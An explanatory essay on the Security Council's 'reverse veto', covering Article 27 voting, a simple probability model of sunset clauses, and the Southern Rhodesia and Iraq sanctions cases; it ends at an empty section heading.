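# The reverse veto: how one permanent member can keep a Security Council measure in force

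## What the reverse veto is and how the voting rule creates it

A reverse veto is the power of one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council to block the Council from ending or changing a measure already in force. The measure may be a trade embargo, an asset freeze, or an authorization, meaning a resolution that permits states to use force for a stated purpose. Unlike an ordinary veto, which prevents the Council from acting, a reverse veto keeps an action going after most of the Council wants to end it. The American legal scholar David Caron named the power in 1993. The UN Charter does not state this power, which arises when the Charter's ordinary voting rule applies to a resolution with no end date.

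### The Council and what it can order

UN member states have given the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council has fifteen members under Article 23 of the United Nations Charter. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot be re-elected immediately. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council can impose legal obligations on all 193 member states.

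Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter gives the Security Council its coercive powers. The Council first determines, under Article 39, that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Article 41 then allows it to order steps short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications with a country or breaking off diplomatic relations. If the Council considers such steps inadequate, it may use air, sea or land forces under Article 42. The drafters expected states to make troops available to the Council through special agreements, but no state ever concluded one. Instead, the Council authorizes willing states to fight with their own forces.

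None of the thirteen articles in Chapter VII sets out how a measure ends. They set no maximum length, require no review, and provide no separate voting rule for ending a measure. Article 39 ties measures to a purpose, which is to "maintain or restore international peace and security", and one might infer that a measure should end once peace is restored. But Chapter VII names no body other than the Council to decide whether that has happened, so the Council must decide it under its usual voting rule.

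### Nine votes and no veto

Each Council member has one vote. Under Article 27, a procedural decision needs nine votes from any members. Any other decision, known as a substantive decision, needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", and this phrase is the whole legal basis of the veto. (The United Nations repertory of practice on Article 27 shows that the threshold was originally seven votes. It rose to nine when the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965.) Lifting an embargo is a substantive decision, just as imposing it was, because it changes what every state may lawfully do.

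The Council has never required all five permanent members to vote yes, although "concurring votes", read literally, would mean that. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on South Africa's rule over Namibia, *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa*. South Africa had argued that the Council's request for the opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The Court rejected the argument. It found that Council presidents and members had consistently, over a long period, treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption, and that a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote". The United Nations' short guide, *Voting System*, presents abstention as the choice for a permanent member that does not fully agree with a text but does not want to block it.

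In practice, therefore, a draft resolution passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. It fails if at least seven members, permanent or elected, withhold their support, or if a single permanent member votes no. In principle, nine elected members could adopt a resolution while all five permanent members abstained.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting. This rule covers decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes but not decisions under Chapter VII, as *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the New York non-profit research group Security Council Report, points out. A permanent member can therefore vote on whether to end the Council's authorization for a war it is fighting, or sanctions on a country with which it has a quarrel. Even where the rule applies, Council members have mostly stopped following it.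 They observed it eight times between 1946 and 1951, and one scholar counted sixteen failures to observe it between 1952 and 1990.

### Caron's definition

Writing with the veto threats of the 1991 Gulf War fresh in mind, Caron distinguished the Security Council's authority to start an action from its authority to end one. The same fifteen states hold both powers and exercise them by the same vote, so a single permanent member can stop a measure from starting and can also keep it in force once it has started. Caron's term "reverse veto" covers the second case, in which a permanent member blocks the Council from terminating or altering something it has already ordered or authorized.

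The legal scholar Jean Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, describes the mechanism as a hesitant government would see it. Any permanent member can veto a resolution before it passes. Once it has passed, only another resolution can undo it, and any permanent member can veto that too, unless the original text provides for its own ending or lawyers can read it as having expired. This favors whichever state most wants the measure to continue, especially if that state also controls how others carry it out.

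The reverse veto includes blocking a change to a measure as well as blocking its end. Suppose the Council finds that an embargo is keeping medicines out, and fourteen members want an exemption. If the text in force provides no way to grant one, the exemption requires a new substantive decision, which one permanent member can veto. That member can block the exemption until it gets something else it wants, without having to defend the embargo as a whole.

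The election rules strengthen this effect over time. Elected members serve two years and cannot be re-elected immediately, so two years after a measure passes, only the five permanent members remain from the Council that adopted it. After a decade of sanctions, the ten elected members may all be states that never voted for the sanctions. Even with the support of four permanent members, they cannot end them if the fifth vetoes.

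Some diplomats used a similar phrase, "reversing the power of the veto", to describe the voting procedure in Resolution 2231, the 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on a website about Council procedure. They meant that the resolution would bring old sanctions back unless the Council voted otherwise, so a veto could no longer keep the sanctions off. That procedure depends on the same fact about vetoes that Caron noticed, but it was deliberately drafted for one resolution, whereas Caron was describing what happens when no one drafts a special procedure.

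### The usual defence of the veto, turned round

The veto has had critics since before the UN existed, but its defenders in 1945 had serious reasons for it. Under the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the League's Council could block action, which led to gridlock. The League also suffered from the absence of the United States. Confining the veto to the great powers was meant to prevent gridlock and keep those powers in the organisation. Governments also accepted, as Security Council Report recounts, that a major power should be able to stop enforcement measures that might draw in its own armed forces. In a joint statement at the San Francisco conference that produced the Charter, the sponsoring governments (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) argued that nobody could expect the permanent members to accept a duty to act "in consequence of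 a decision in which they had not concurred". Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the doubters they were free to defeat the veto and tear up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy.

The defence rests on the idea that the great powers should act together only when they agree. The voting rule was supposed to protect each of them from being forced into enforcement by the others. Caron's point was that the reverse veto turns this idea round, because one power can keep the others enforcing a measure after they have stopped agreeing on it. Four permanent members may have concluded that a joint action has achieved its purpose, has failed, or is doing more harm than good. If the fifth disagrees, the action continues, and Article 25 still obliges the four to apply sanctions they no longer support.

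One reply is that the four did concur when the resolution passed. Read literally, the 1945 statement objects only to duties arising from a decision in which a permanent member had no say, and these members had a say and could have demanded an end date. This reply has some force against a government that voted yes understanding the consequences. It has less against one that abstained because it did not want to block the resolution, and less still when circumstances have changed greatly since the vote. Consent to an embargo while an invading army is in occupation is weak evidence of consent to the same embargo ten years after the army has left.

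A better reply is that sanctions are supposed to change a government's behaviour, and that government has less reason to change if it can escape them by winning over a single permanent member. Making a measure hard to end makes it a more believable threat, and abolishing the reverse veto would give up some of this advantage. But the argument only supports a high bar for ending a measure, such as ten or twelve votes out of fifteen. It does not explain why one particular state should be able to keep the measure running against the other fourteen. Leverage also depends on the target believing that compliance will bring relief, and a permanent member that will never vote for relief destroys that belief.

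The argument applies a little differently to authorizations of force, which permit states to fight without requiring them to. A permanent member that has changed its mind can keep its own soldiers at home, but it cannot withdraw the Council's permission from the states that are still fighting.

### The default outcome

The reverse veto depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if the Council adopts nothing. Suppose an embargo has no end date, and fourteen members want to lift it while one permanent member wants to keep it. A draft to lift the embargo gets fourteen votes, but the permanent member vetoes it and the embargo continues. If the same embargo had a one-year limit, keeping it past that year would require a resolution to renew it. With the members' views unchanged, the renewal draft would get only one vote and the embargo would end. The time limit changes which side needs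 a resolution and is therefore exposed to the veto.

Suppose that after some years each of the five permanent members independently has a probability *p* of wanting the measure ended, and that each will veto any draft it disagrees with. An open-ended measure ends only if all five want it ended, which has probability *p*⁵. A time-limited measure survives only if all five want it renewed, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁵, so it ends with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. If the five disagree, the default outcome applies, so an open-ended measure stays in force and a time-limited one expires.

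| Chance that each permanent member wants the measure ended | Open-ended measure ends | Time-limited measure ends | Default outcome decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 59% | over 99.9% | 41% |

The middle row is the easiest to check by hand. Five members, each equally likely to want the measure kept or ended, can form thirty-two patterns of opinion. An open-ended measure ends in only one of them, where all five want it ended, while a time-limited measure ends in thirty-one. In the thirty patterns where the members disagree, the outcome depends on whether the resolution was originally drafted with a time limit. In the bottom row, each permanent member is 90 per cent likely to want the measure ended, yet an open-ended measure still has about a two in five chance of staying in force. An open-ended measure has an even chance of ending when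 *p* is about 0.87, and a time-limited one when *p* is about 0.13.

In the model, a time limit can also end a measure that most permanent members want to keep. If each member is only 20 per cent likely to want the measure to end, a majority will usually favour keeping it, but it still ends about two times in three because any one of them can veto its renewal.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out a good deal, including the ten elected members. Even if all five permanent members want to end a measure, they need four more votes to reach nine. If each elected member also has an even chance of wanting it ended, the chance of ending an open-ended measure drops slightly, from the 3.1 per cent in the middle row to about 2.6.

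Abstention matters more, because the model treats every disagreement as a veto. In practice, a permanent member may want to keep a measure but not care enough to block its ending alone. Suppose opinion is evenly split, as in the middle row, but only half of the members on either side would cast a veto. Leaving aside the need for nine votes, an open-ended measure then ends about 24 per cent of the time and a time-limited one about 76 per cent. The gap is still wide, but much narrower than the 3 and 97 per cent that result when every disagreement is a veto.

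The assumption of independence is false. Security Council Report finds that China has cast fifteen vetoes since 2007, all together with Russia. Between 1974 and 1981, Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia. If the five members voted as two solid blocs, the middle row would be 25 per cent and 75 per cent, and the default outcome would settle half of all cases. Real alignment is looser, since China has often abstained where Russia vetoed alone, on subjects from Syria to Mali. The true figure probably lies between the results for two blocs and for five independent members, and it will vary with the country under sanctions.

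Bargaining is the hardest omission to repair because it changes members' views. When a measure is open-ended, the states that want to end it have to offer something to the state that does not. A time limit moves that burden to the states that want renewal. Governments know this in advance, and Galbraith observes that the difficulty of undoing resolutions can make Council members wary of letting them pass. So the open-ended measures that exist are a nonrandom sample. No permanent member feared them enough to block them at the start, either because all five were confident or because some did not look far ahead.

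The Council can address the reverse veto without amending the Charter. An amendment to Article 27 would need ratification by all five permanent members, so it is unlikely to succeed. But a resolution can specify what happens if the Council takes no further action. Galbraith notes that a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a fixed date unless the Council renews it, largely removes the fear of a reverse veto. Caron proposed that a resolution specify a majority that could vote to end the measure without being subject to a veto.

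### Telling a reverse veto from a lack of votes

A reverse veto keeps a measure in force only when at least nine members are ready to end or change it, so that it would have ended or changed if the permanent member's no had counted like any other state's. A measure can also outlive its usefulness because fewer than nine members vote to end it, as can happen in any body that requires more than a bare majority. If eight members vote to lift sanctions and seven abstain, the draft fails for want of a ninth vote, even if all seven abstainers are elected members. If eight vote to lift sanctions and a permanent member votes against, the draft would have failed without the veto.

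In practice the Council seldom reaches a vote that would settle the question. By the end of 2025, according to Security Council Report, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments: 155 by the Soviet Union and then Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by Britain, 21 by China, 18 by France, and two that the official record does not attribute to any member. These totals do not separate drafts that would start a measure from drafts that would end one. They also leave out what diplomats call the pocket veto, in which a permanent member lets it be known that it would vote no, and the sponsors water the draft down or never put it forward. Sponsors mostly circulate a draft as a Council document only when they reasonably expect it to be adopted, so a successful threat tends to leave no Council document.

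There is reason to think that the reverse veto is hidden in this way even more thoroughly than the ordinary veto. A fresh invasion or massacre creates pressure for a vote, and a permanent member that wants the Council to stay out may have to cast its veto publicly. Sanctions already in force need no vote to continue, so a state that wants to keep them can wait for the others to give up trying to end them. Since 2022, a standing rule has also required the General Assembly to meet and debate the matter whenever a permanent member casts a veto. Threatening a veto triggers no such debate, which gives permanent members another reason to obstruct quietly rather than openly.

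A low count of cast reverse vetoes is therefore poor evidence that the power goes unused. The absence of a draft to lift sanctions is also poor evidence that the power was used, because it may mean only that nobody could find nine votes. Security Council Report suggests that anyone documenting pocket vetoes should ask whether a draft existed, which member made the threat and how it conveyed it, and warns that the people involved may give conflicting accounts. Documenting a reverse veto also requires showing that nine members would have voted to end or change the measure, which proof of a threat does not establish.

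## Who may end a measure: the Southern Rhodesia sanctions

A reverse veto works only if a measure cannot end without a Council vote. If an embargo stopped binding states once the threat behind it had gone, vetoing a draft to lift it would not keep it in force. The Charter has no rule on whether a resolution with no end date can end by itself, so states have had to answer that question in practice. They came closest to a direct answer in December 1979, when Britain and the United States stopped applying the Council's sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, before the Council had voted to end them.

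Britain argued that the sanctions had lapsed automatically because the reason for them had gone. Its opponents held that only the Council could end the sanctions, because it had imposed them.

### What the sanctions were for

On 11 November 1965 the white-minority government of Ian Smith declared Southern Rhodesia independent of Britain. The General Assembly passed a resolution on the crisis within hours, according to the United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* (2024). The Security Council moved more slowly. In Resolution 232 of December 1966 it determined that the situation was a threat to international peace and ordered partial sanctions, and in Resolution 253 of May 1968 it extended them to almost all trade. It set no end date, but it called on Britain, the colonial power, to end the rebellion and to enable the people of the territory to secure their rights under the Charter. A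 British government could achieve the first aim without the second.

The historian Mlambo finds that most countries, including some that had led the effort to impose the sanctions, broke them or did little to enforce them. But a government that lets its companies trade illegally is not claiming that the sanctions have ended, and for several years nobody needed to ask who could end them.

The question came up in November 1971, when Britain agreed settlement terms with Smith. The terms offered slow progress towards majority rule with no date for reaching it, and Britain would have dropped its sanctions once the settlement took effect. The settlement depended on the population accepting the terms. In May 1972 a British commission reported that most Africans rejected them, so Britain never had to defend lifting sanctions on that basis.

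On 28 February 1972, while the commission was still at work, the Council adopted Resolution 314, which reaffirmed that the sanctions would remain fully in force until the aims of Resolution 253 were completely achieved. Thirteen members voted in favour, and Britain and the United States abstained. The resolution ruled out ending the sanctions because of a partial settlement, but left open who would decide when the aims had been achieved. Those who believed the sanctions could lapse could read "until the aims are achieved" as a condition that ends them when it is met, while their opponents could read it as the Council's promise not to lift them earlier.

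### From Lancaster House to Resolution 460

In September 1979, Britain convened a conference of all the parties to the war at Lancaster House in London. On 7 November, while the talks continued, the foreign secretary told Parliament that some sanctions would expire under British law and that the government would lift the rest as soon as a British governor arrived in Salisbury, the Rhodesian capital.

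The Council's sanctions committee for Southern Rhodesia met urgently the next day. Its chairman, Ampim Blankson of Nigeria, sent the resulting statement to the Council with his *Letter dated 9 November 1979*. The committee held that only the Security Council, which had imposed the sanctions, had a right to lift them, and that all states should keep applying them until the aims of Resolution 253 had been completely achieved. It added that Britain itself had asked for the sanctions.

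Britain dissociated itself from the committee's statement, calling it inaccurate and unjustified. The United States declined to take part in considering it because of the talks in London. France and Portugal entered reservations, and Norway took no position, all three because they had not had time to get instructions. The statement therefore shows what ten of the fifteen Council members thought. It also shows that in early November Britain could not have found nine votes to lift the sanctions, whatever the Soviet Union did.

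The governor arrived on 12 December. That day Britain's ambassador to the UN, Anthony Parsons, wrote to the president of the Council in a *Letter dated 12 December 1979* that the rebellion was over because the military and police commanders had accepted the governor's authority. He argued that the situation the Council had found in 1966 to be a threat to peace had therefore "been remedied" and the purpose of the sanctions "achieved". In Britain's view, every member state's obligations under Article 25 were now "discharged", though Britain was ending only its own sanctions.

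The United States lifted its sanctions on 16 December. A 1978 amendment by Senators Clifford Case and Jacob Javits had already given the president a way to do this without the Council. The Heritage Foundation's *Rhodesia and Case-Javits* describes the amendment, which required the US government to stop enforcing the sanctions after late December 1978 if the president made certain findings about Rhodesia.

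African governments objected at once. In his *Letter dated 14 December 1979*, Blaise Rabetafika, Madagascar's ambassador and chairman of the African Group at the UN, called the British action "completely unacceptable and illegal". He wrote that only a Security Council decision could revoke Resolution 253, and that a state that acted alone violated Article 25. He also disputed the facts, writing that the parties had not laid down their arms and that the continuing state of war still threatened international peace.

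Four days later the General Assembly adopted its own resolution, *Question of Southern Rhodesia* (1979), by 107 votes to 16 with 21 abstentions. In the preamble, the Assembly deplored the decisions of unnamed "certain states" to lift sanctions unilaterally in violation of the Council's measures. The Assembly also hailed the Patriotic Front, the guerrilla alliance fighting Smith's forces, as the sole legitimate representative of the Zimbabwean people. A government could have voted no over that phrase alone, so the vote is only a rough guide to opinion on the legal point. The Soviet Union sent the Council a *Letter dated 21 December 1979* denouncing Britain's decision to stop imposing the sanctions.

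On that same 21 December the parties signed the Lancaster House agreement, and the Council adopted *Security Council resolution 460 (1979)* by thirteen votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia abstaining. In the preamble, the Council noted with satisfaction that the conference had produced a constitution providing for genuine majority rule and a ceasefire. It then called on member states to terminate their measures against Southern Rhodesia and dissolved the sanctions committee.

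The wording suited everyone because the African Group could treat the resolution as the Council decision it had insisted on, while Britain could vote for it as a formality, since in its view the obligations had already ended. The Council did not rule on whether Britain and the United States had broken the law in the days before the vote. Still, if the obligations had ended on 12 December, the Council had no need to call on states to terminate the measures, so its vote somewhat supports the African Group's position.

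### The case for lapse

The best legal argument for lapse starts from Article 39, which requires the Council to find a threat before it can impose measures. Once the threat has gone, so has the basis for the measures, and it is odd to hold states to an obligation that the Council could not impose afresh. Parsons's letter follows this argument closely. Britain claimed that events had already brought the resolution to an end, and did not claim a right to repeal it.

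There is also a practical argument for lapse, which is that it avoids an absurd result. If the Soviet Union had voted no on 21 December instead of abstaining, the sanctions would have stayed in force even though thirteen members wanted them ended. Zimbabwe held elections in February 1980 and became independent under majority rule that April. Unless Moscow relented, every UN member would then have had a legal duty to embargo the state that the sanctions were meant to bring about.

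The weakness of lapse is that every state judges for itself whether the reason for a measure has gone. Parsons and Rabetafika wrote two days apart about the same country and described different threats. Britain saw the threat as a rebellion against the Crown, which ended when the governor took office, while the African Group saw it as a colonial war that was still going on. Parsons acknowledged that the ceasefire arrangements were still under discussion. Each side could cite one of the two aims in Resolution 253, and no court had automatic jurisdiction to choose between them.

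Earlier that year, governments had disagreed about whether the reason for the sanctions had gone. In April 1979 Rhodesia held an election that produced its first black prime minister, although the guerrilla movements took no part and the war continued. Many American senators thought the election was enough to end sanctions. President Carter, applying the Case-Javits test, decided in June that it was not. The Council had already declared the election void. If each government may decide for itself that the reason has gone, the sanctions could have lapsed in April for one, in December for another, and not at all for a third.

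States that want to trade with the target also have a motive to find that the threat has passed. For example, if the 1971 settlement terms had gone through, Britain could have announced that the rebellion was over, as it did in 1979, while the white minority kept control indefinitely. Sanctions lose much of their force when a large trading partner leaves, so the government most eager to end them would in effect decide for the rest.

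Britain had a narrower argument. Parsons relied on the Council's repeated acknowledgment that Britain, as administering power, had unique responsibility for Southern Rhodesia. On that reading, Britain was the right judge of whether a rebellion against it had ended, and other states could not use the precedent for sanctions on countries they did not administer. But this cannot explain the American decision, since the United States did not administer Southern Rhodesia. It also fits badly with the purpose of the sanctions, because by 1968 the Council was asking for more than the restoration of British rule.

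### The case for requiring a Council vote

If only the Council can end a measure, one body decides, and the measure ends for every state on the same date. The target also knows whom it must satisfy. But states that think the measure should end sooner have to keep complying until the vote. In 1979 the delay was only nine days, from the British letter to Resolution 460, and in that time the parties completed a ceasefire that had not existed when Britain declared the threat remedied.

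The Council's vote gave states a common answer on whether the sanctions still applied, so a firm in Lagos and a firm in London were under the same rule on the same day. Its judgement need not be more accurate than anyone else's to do this, and the Council may have ended the sanctions too early. Gabon, Nigeria and Zambia all voted for Resolution 460, yet a month later, in a *Letter dated 25 January 1980*, the African Group asked for an urgent Council meeting about an "explosive situation" and what it called gross British violations of the Lancaster House agreement.

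The objection to letting only the Council end a measure is the reverse veto: one permanent member can keep the measure in force. If the Soviet Union had voted no in December 1979, it alone would have decided that the sanctions continued. A defender can reply that states would have ignored sanctions on independent Zimbabwe, and they probably would have. But that reply weakens the defence, because it relies on states breaking a rule whose whole merit is that everyone obeys it. It also lets each state decide for itself whether a measure still applies, as happened, on different legal grounds, when Russia and China refused to recognise the restored UN sanctions on Iran.

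The case for a single judge does not require that judge to be the Council acting under the veto, since a resolution can provide otherwise. But if the drafters have not done so, either each state may declare the measure ended or a single permanent member can keep it in force. The first is worse for sanctions in general because it would weaken every sanctions regime from the start, while the second does harm only when a permanent member holds out.

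### Britain and the United States change sides

Caron pointed out in 1993 that Britain and the United States later reversed the position they had taken on Rhodesia. In 1979 they acted on the view that sanctions end when their purpose is achieved. In early 1991 the Soviet Union proposed a peace plan under which the resolutions on Iraq would have ceased to have effect after Iraq withdrew from Kuwait. Britain and the United States then relied on the view that only the Council could end what it had ordered. The Soviet Union had also changed its position, since in 1979 it had denounced Britain for acting on much the same theory that its own plan now reflected.

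The two governments could have distinguished the cases. Britain had a special responsibility for Rhodesia that nobody had for Iraq, and the Council's aims in the Gulf went beyond getting Iraqi troops out of Kuwait. Both differences are real, but they bear on whether the purpose had been achieved, not on who decides. Interest explains the change more simply. A permanent member benefits from a rule requiring a vote to end a measure if it wants the measure to continue, and from a rule letting the measure lapse without a vote if it wants to stop applying it but doubts that it can get a resolution through.

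Britain and the United States were the two permanent members that acted in 1979 on the view that the sanctions had lapsed without a Council decision. Later they too insisted that ending a measure required such a decision. Their change of position matters as evidence of the law because it made the Rhodesian episode look less like a precedent and more like a breach that the Council had chosen to overlook.

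Most later writing takes the same view. Caron concluded that a resolution without a termination clause remains in force until the Council acts to end it. Lutz Oette's 2002 article on the Iraq sanctions found general agreement that only the Council can end sanctions it has imposed. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 2010 opinion on Kosovo. It treated the 1999 resolution that placed the territory under UN administration as still in force nine years later, because the resolution had no termination clause and the Council had not repealed it. However, that resolution provided that the UN presence would continue unless the Council decided otherwise, so the opinion is weaker support where a text has no such provision.

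Agreement is not quite complete, since Galbraith allows that a resolution might still "be interpreted to expire as a matter of law", citing Caron's discussion and a 2011 article by Marko Divac Öberg on the Kosovo resolutions. Such an argument is easier to defend than Britain's in 1979 if the resolution names a specific event, such as the signing of a treaty, because governments can check whether it has happened. The argument helps much less when a resolution lasts until peace and security are restored, because governments would again disagree over who decides whether they have been.

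## The Iraq sanctions, 1990 to 2003

The Iraq sanctions were already in force when Caron wrote in 1993, and they ran for another ten years. On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council adopted *Security Council resolution 661 (1990)* by thirteen votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. It ordered all states to stop trading with Iraq and to send its government no money. The only exceptions were for medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. The aim was to make Iraq withdraw and to restore Kuwait's government. The Council set no end date. It also created a sanctions committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee the embargo.

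The exceptions for food and medicine were less useful to Iraq than they appear. In *Between Iraq and a hard place*, a sharp critique of his own government's policy, the British political scientist Eric Herring (2002) points out that Iraq imported most of both, and that for a year the UN offered it no way to earn the money to buy them.

By the end of February 1991 a coalition acting under Resolution 678 had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. On the theory Britain had used over Rhodesia, the sanctions should have lapsed soon afterwards. Instead, the Council gave them new purposes on 3 April in Resolution 687 (1991), which set the terms of the ceasefire. The resolution passed by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. All five permanent members voted for it, so France, China and the Soviet Union did not use the chance to insist on an end date. France, China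 and Russia, which took over the Soviet seat that December, later spent years trying to get the sanctions eased.

### Paragraphs 21 and 22

Resolution 687 split the embargo into two parts with different terms. Paragraph 21 dealt with goods going into Iraq. Food could now enter after notice to the sanctions committee, and other essential civilian goods could enter if no committee member objected. The Council promised to review the rest of the import ban every sixty days and decide whether to reduce or lift it based on the Iraqi government's "policies and practices".

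Paragraph 22 covered Iraq's exports, which in practice meant oil. The ban on them would have "no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a scheme to compensate Iraq's victims and agreed that Iraq had completed the weapons terms in paragraphs 8 to 13. Those terms required Iraq to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. Iraq also had to give up material usable in nuclear weapons, declare all such weapons and material within fifteen days, and accept inspections and long-term monitoring. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled everything except the nuclear work, which went to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

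The words "upon Council agreement" in paragraph 22 let any permanent member keep the export ban in force, because agreeing that Iraq had complied was a substantive decision and therefore subject to veto. The rest of the paragraph reads almost like an automatic release. The drafters could instead have made the ban end when the inspectors reported the work complete. The decision would then have belonged to the inspectors, and no state could have vetoed their report.

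The reviews held every sixty days did not help end the import ban either, because the ban stayed in force if members failed to agree.

The vague conditions made the veto easier to use. Paragraph 21 referred to the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", which could cover almost anything it did, and to "all relevant resolutions", which some members took to include Resolution 688, the Council's demand that Iraq stop repressing its own people. Paragraph 22 was more specific, but one of the actions it required Iraq to complete was a promise never to acquire banned weapons. That could mean either that making the promise was enough or that Iraq could never complete the action.

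Sarah Graham-Brown's *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (1995) quotes a 1994 study by Ian Johnstone, according to which nothing could change until all five permanent members decided that the resolution's objectives, "as defined by each of them", had been met. Hans von Sponeck, who ran the UN humanitarian programme in Baghdad until he resigned in protest in 2000, wrote in *Iraq* (2002) that some Council members defended the imprecision as "constructive ambiguity". Such ambiguity helps fifteen governments agree on a text, but it puts whoever later wants the text relaxed at a disadvantage.

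### An unwritten condition

Within six weeks of the ceasefire vote, two permanent members, the United States and Britain, had said they would keep the sanctions until Saddam Hussein lost power, a condition that Resolution 687 does not contain. On 7 May 1991 Robert Gates, deputy national security adviser to President George H. W. Bush, said that all possible sanctions would stay until Saddam was gone. Three days later the British prime minister, John Major, told a party conference that Britain would veto any resolution designed to weaken the sanctions "for so long as Saddam Hussein remains in power". Bush said much the same on 20 May.

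Major's threat closely matches Caron's definition, since it covered weakening the sanctions as well as ending them. It also shows that a permanent member can veto a draft without explaining which requirement the target has failed to meet. The demand that Iraq change its leader fits badly with the preamble to Resolution 687, in which the Council affirmed Iraq's sovereignty and political independence.

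The American and British governments softened their position in 1993. A week before he took office, Bill Clinton told a newspaper that he believed in deathbed conversions and that Saddam Hussein could have a different relationship with the United States if he changed his behaviour. Clinton backed away from the remark almost at once, but by the end of March the two governments had stopped naming Saddam's removal as a condition for lifting the sanctions and called instead for full compliance with the Council's resolutions. That November Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its weapons industries, which it had refused for two years.

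From 1994 the permanent members were openly divided. Russia, France and China held that Iraq was close to meeting the terms of paragraph 22, and that once it did, the Council had to lift the restrictions on its oil exports, even if other disputes remained. Britain and the United States opposed lifting the sanctions in stages and wanted Iraq to comply with every relevant resolution first. The text better supports the Russian, French and Chinese view, because the phrase about all relevant resolutions appears in paragraph 21, which covers imports, while paragraph 22 refers only to the weapons terms and the compensation scheme.

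France and Russia had a financial interest in how the sanctions terms were read. Both were discussing new oil fields in southern Iraq, as Graham-Brown reports, and Iraq owed Russia large debts. In October 1994 Iraqi troops moved towards the Kuwaiti border, which the Americans and British took as proof that Iraq's intentions had not changed. Russia used the crisis to broker a bargain in which Iraq would recognise Kuwait's border and the Council would lift the restrictions on Iraqi oil exports after a six-month trial of the monitoring system. Iraq recognised the border in November, but the Council did not adopt the timetable.

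Graham-Brown also describes how the demand for a new leader continued in another form. Resolution 688 required the Iraqi government to stop repressing its people, and American officials said they did not think it could stay in power if it did. If they were right, insisting on the resolution amounted to insisting on a change of government.

Later American statements were blunter. In March 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq must also prove its peaceful intentions, and that the evidence was overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions would never be peaceful. The preamble to Resolution 687 gave her some support, since it mentioned the need to be assured of Iraq's peaceful intentions. But the Council had not made that assurance a condition of paragraph 22. In November 1997 Clinton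 said the sanctions would be there "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". A year later he signed an act of Congress that made removing Saddam a stated aim of American policy.

### Iraq's concealment

Iraq, for its part, lied to the inspectors from the start. In April 1991, before Gates or Major had spoken, it declared that it had no biological weapons and understated its chemical and missile stocks. That summer it secretly destroyed a large part of what it had hidden. This broke paragraph 8, which called for destruction under international supervision, and left inspectors trying to confirm that weapons Iraq had denied owning were gone.

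The biological programme is the best evidence for the American and British case. In early 1995, when France and Russia were arguing that Iraq had nearly complied, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, was still questioning Iraq's answers about its past biological and chemical work. Graham-Brown found that both sides cited him, because he also reported that the monitoring system was in place. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, and handed over more than half a million pages of documents that it said it had found on Kamel's chicken farm. If the Council had lifted the embargo on Iraqi oil that spring, it would have been relying on false declarations.

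By 1998 the evidence on Iraq's disarmament was more mixed. Herring draws on the inspectors' reports. In October UNSCOM wrote that disarmament was possibly near its end for missiles and chemical weapons, though it still wanted more information, particularly about the nerve agent VX, and questions about biological weapons remained open. In December the IAEA reported that it had eliminated Iraq's nuclear programme "efficiently and effectively". But paragraph 22 allowed relief only when all the disarmament requirements were met, so Iraq got none for the nuclear work alone. Granting partial relief would have required a new decision, which a permanent member could veto.

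Inspections broke down that autumn. Iraq had stopped cooperating with disarmament work in August, after UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, declined to certify it as disarmed. The Council offered a comprehensive review of Iraq's compliance. Russia, France and China wanted its terms to include a commitment to lift the restrictions on Iraq's exports once Iraq had met paragraph 22, and the United States refused. The Council sent Iraq the terms on 30 October, and the next day Iraq ended all cooperation. It backed down in November under threat of bombing, but Butler reported in December that it was still obstructing inspections. On 16 December, without waiting for the Council to discuss his report, the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. The inspectors had left the day before and did not return for almost four years.

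Responsibility for the collapse was disputed from the beginning. In the Council a year later, Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, blamed Washington and London for bypassing the Council, and China's ambassador accused UNSCOM of misleading it. UNSCOM's standing had also suffered from press reports in January 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. That gave Iraq a real grievance, but it does not explain why Iraq had spent four years denying a weapons programme it had.

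Investigators settled most of the factual questions after the 2003 invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The team found a few old chemical shells but no stockpile and no restarted nuclear effort. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once the sanctions were gone, and had kept others guessing partly to deter Iran. So by about 1992 Iraq had probably met the main practical purpose of the weapons terms, but in a way that no one could certify. The finding about Saddam's intentions supports the view that the sanctions were holding him back.

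### Holds in the sanctions committee

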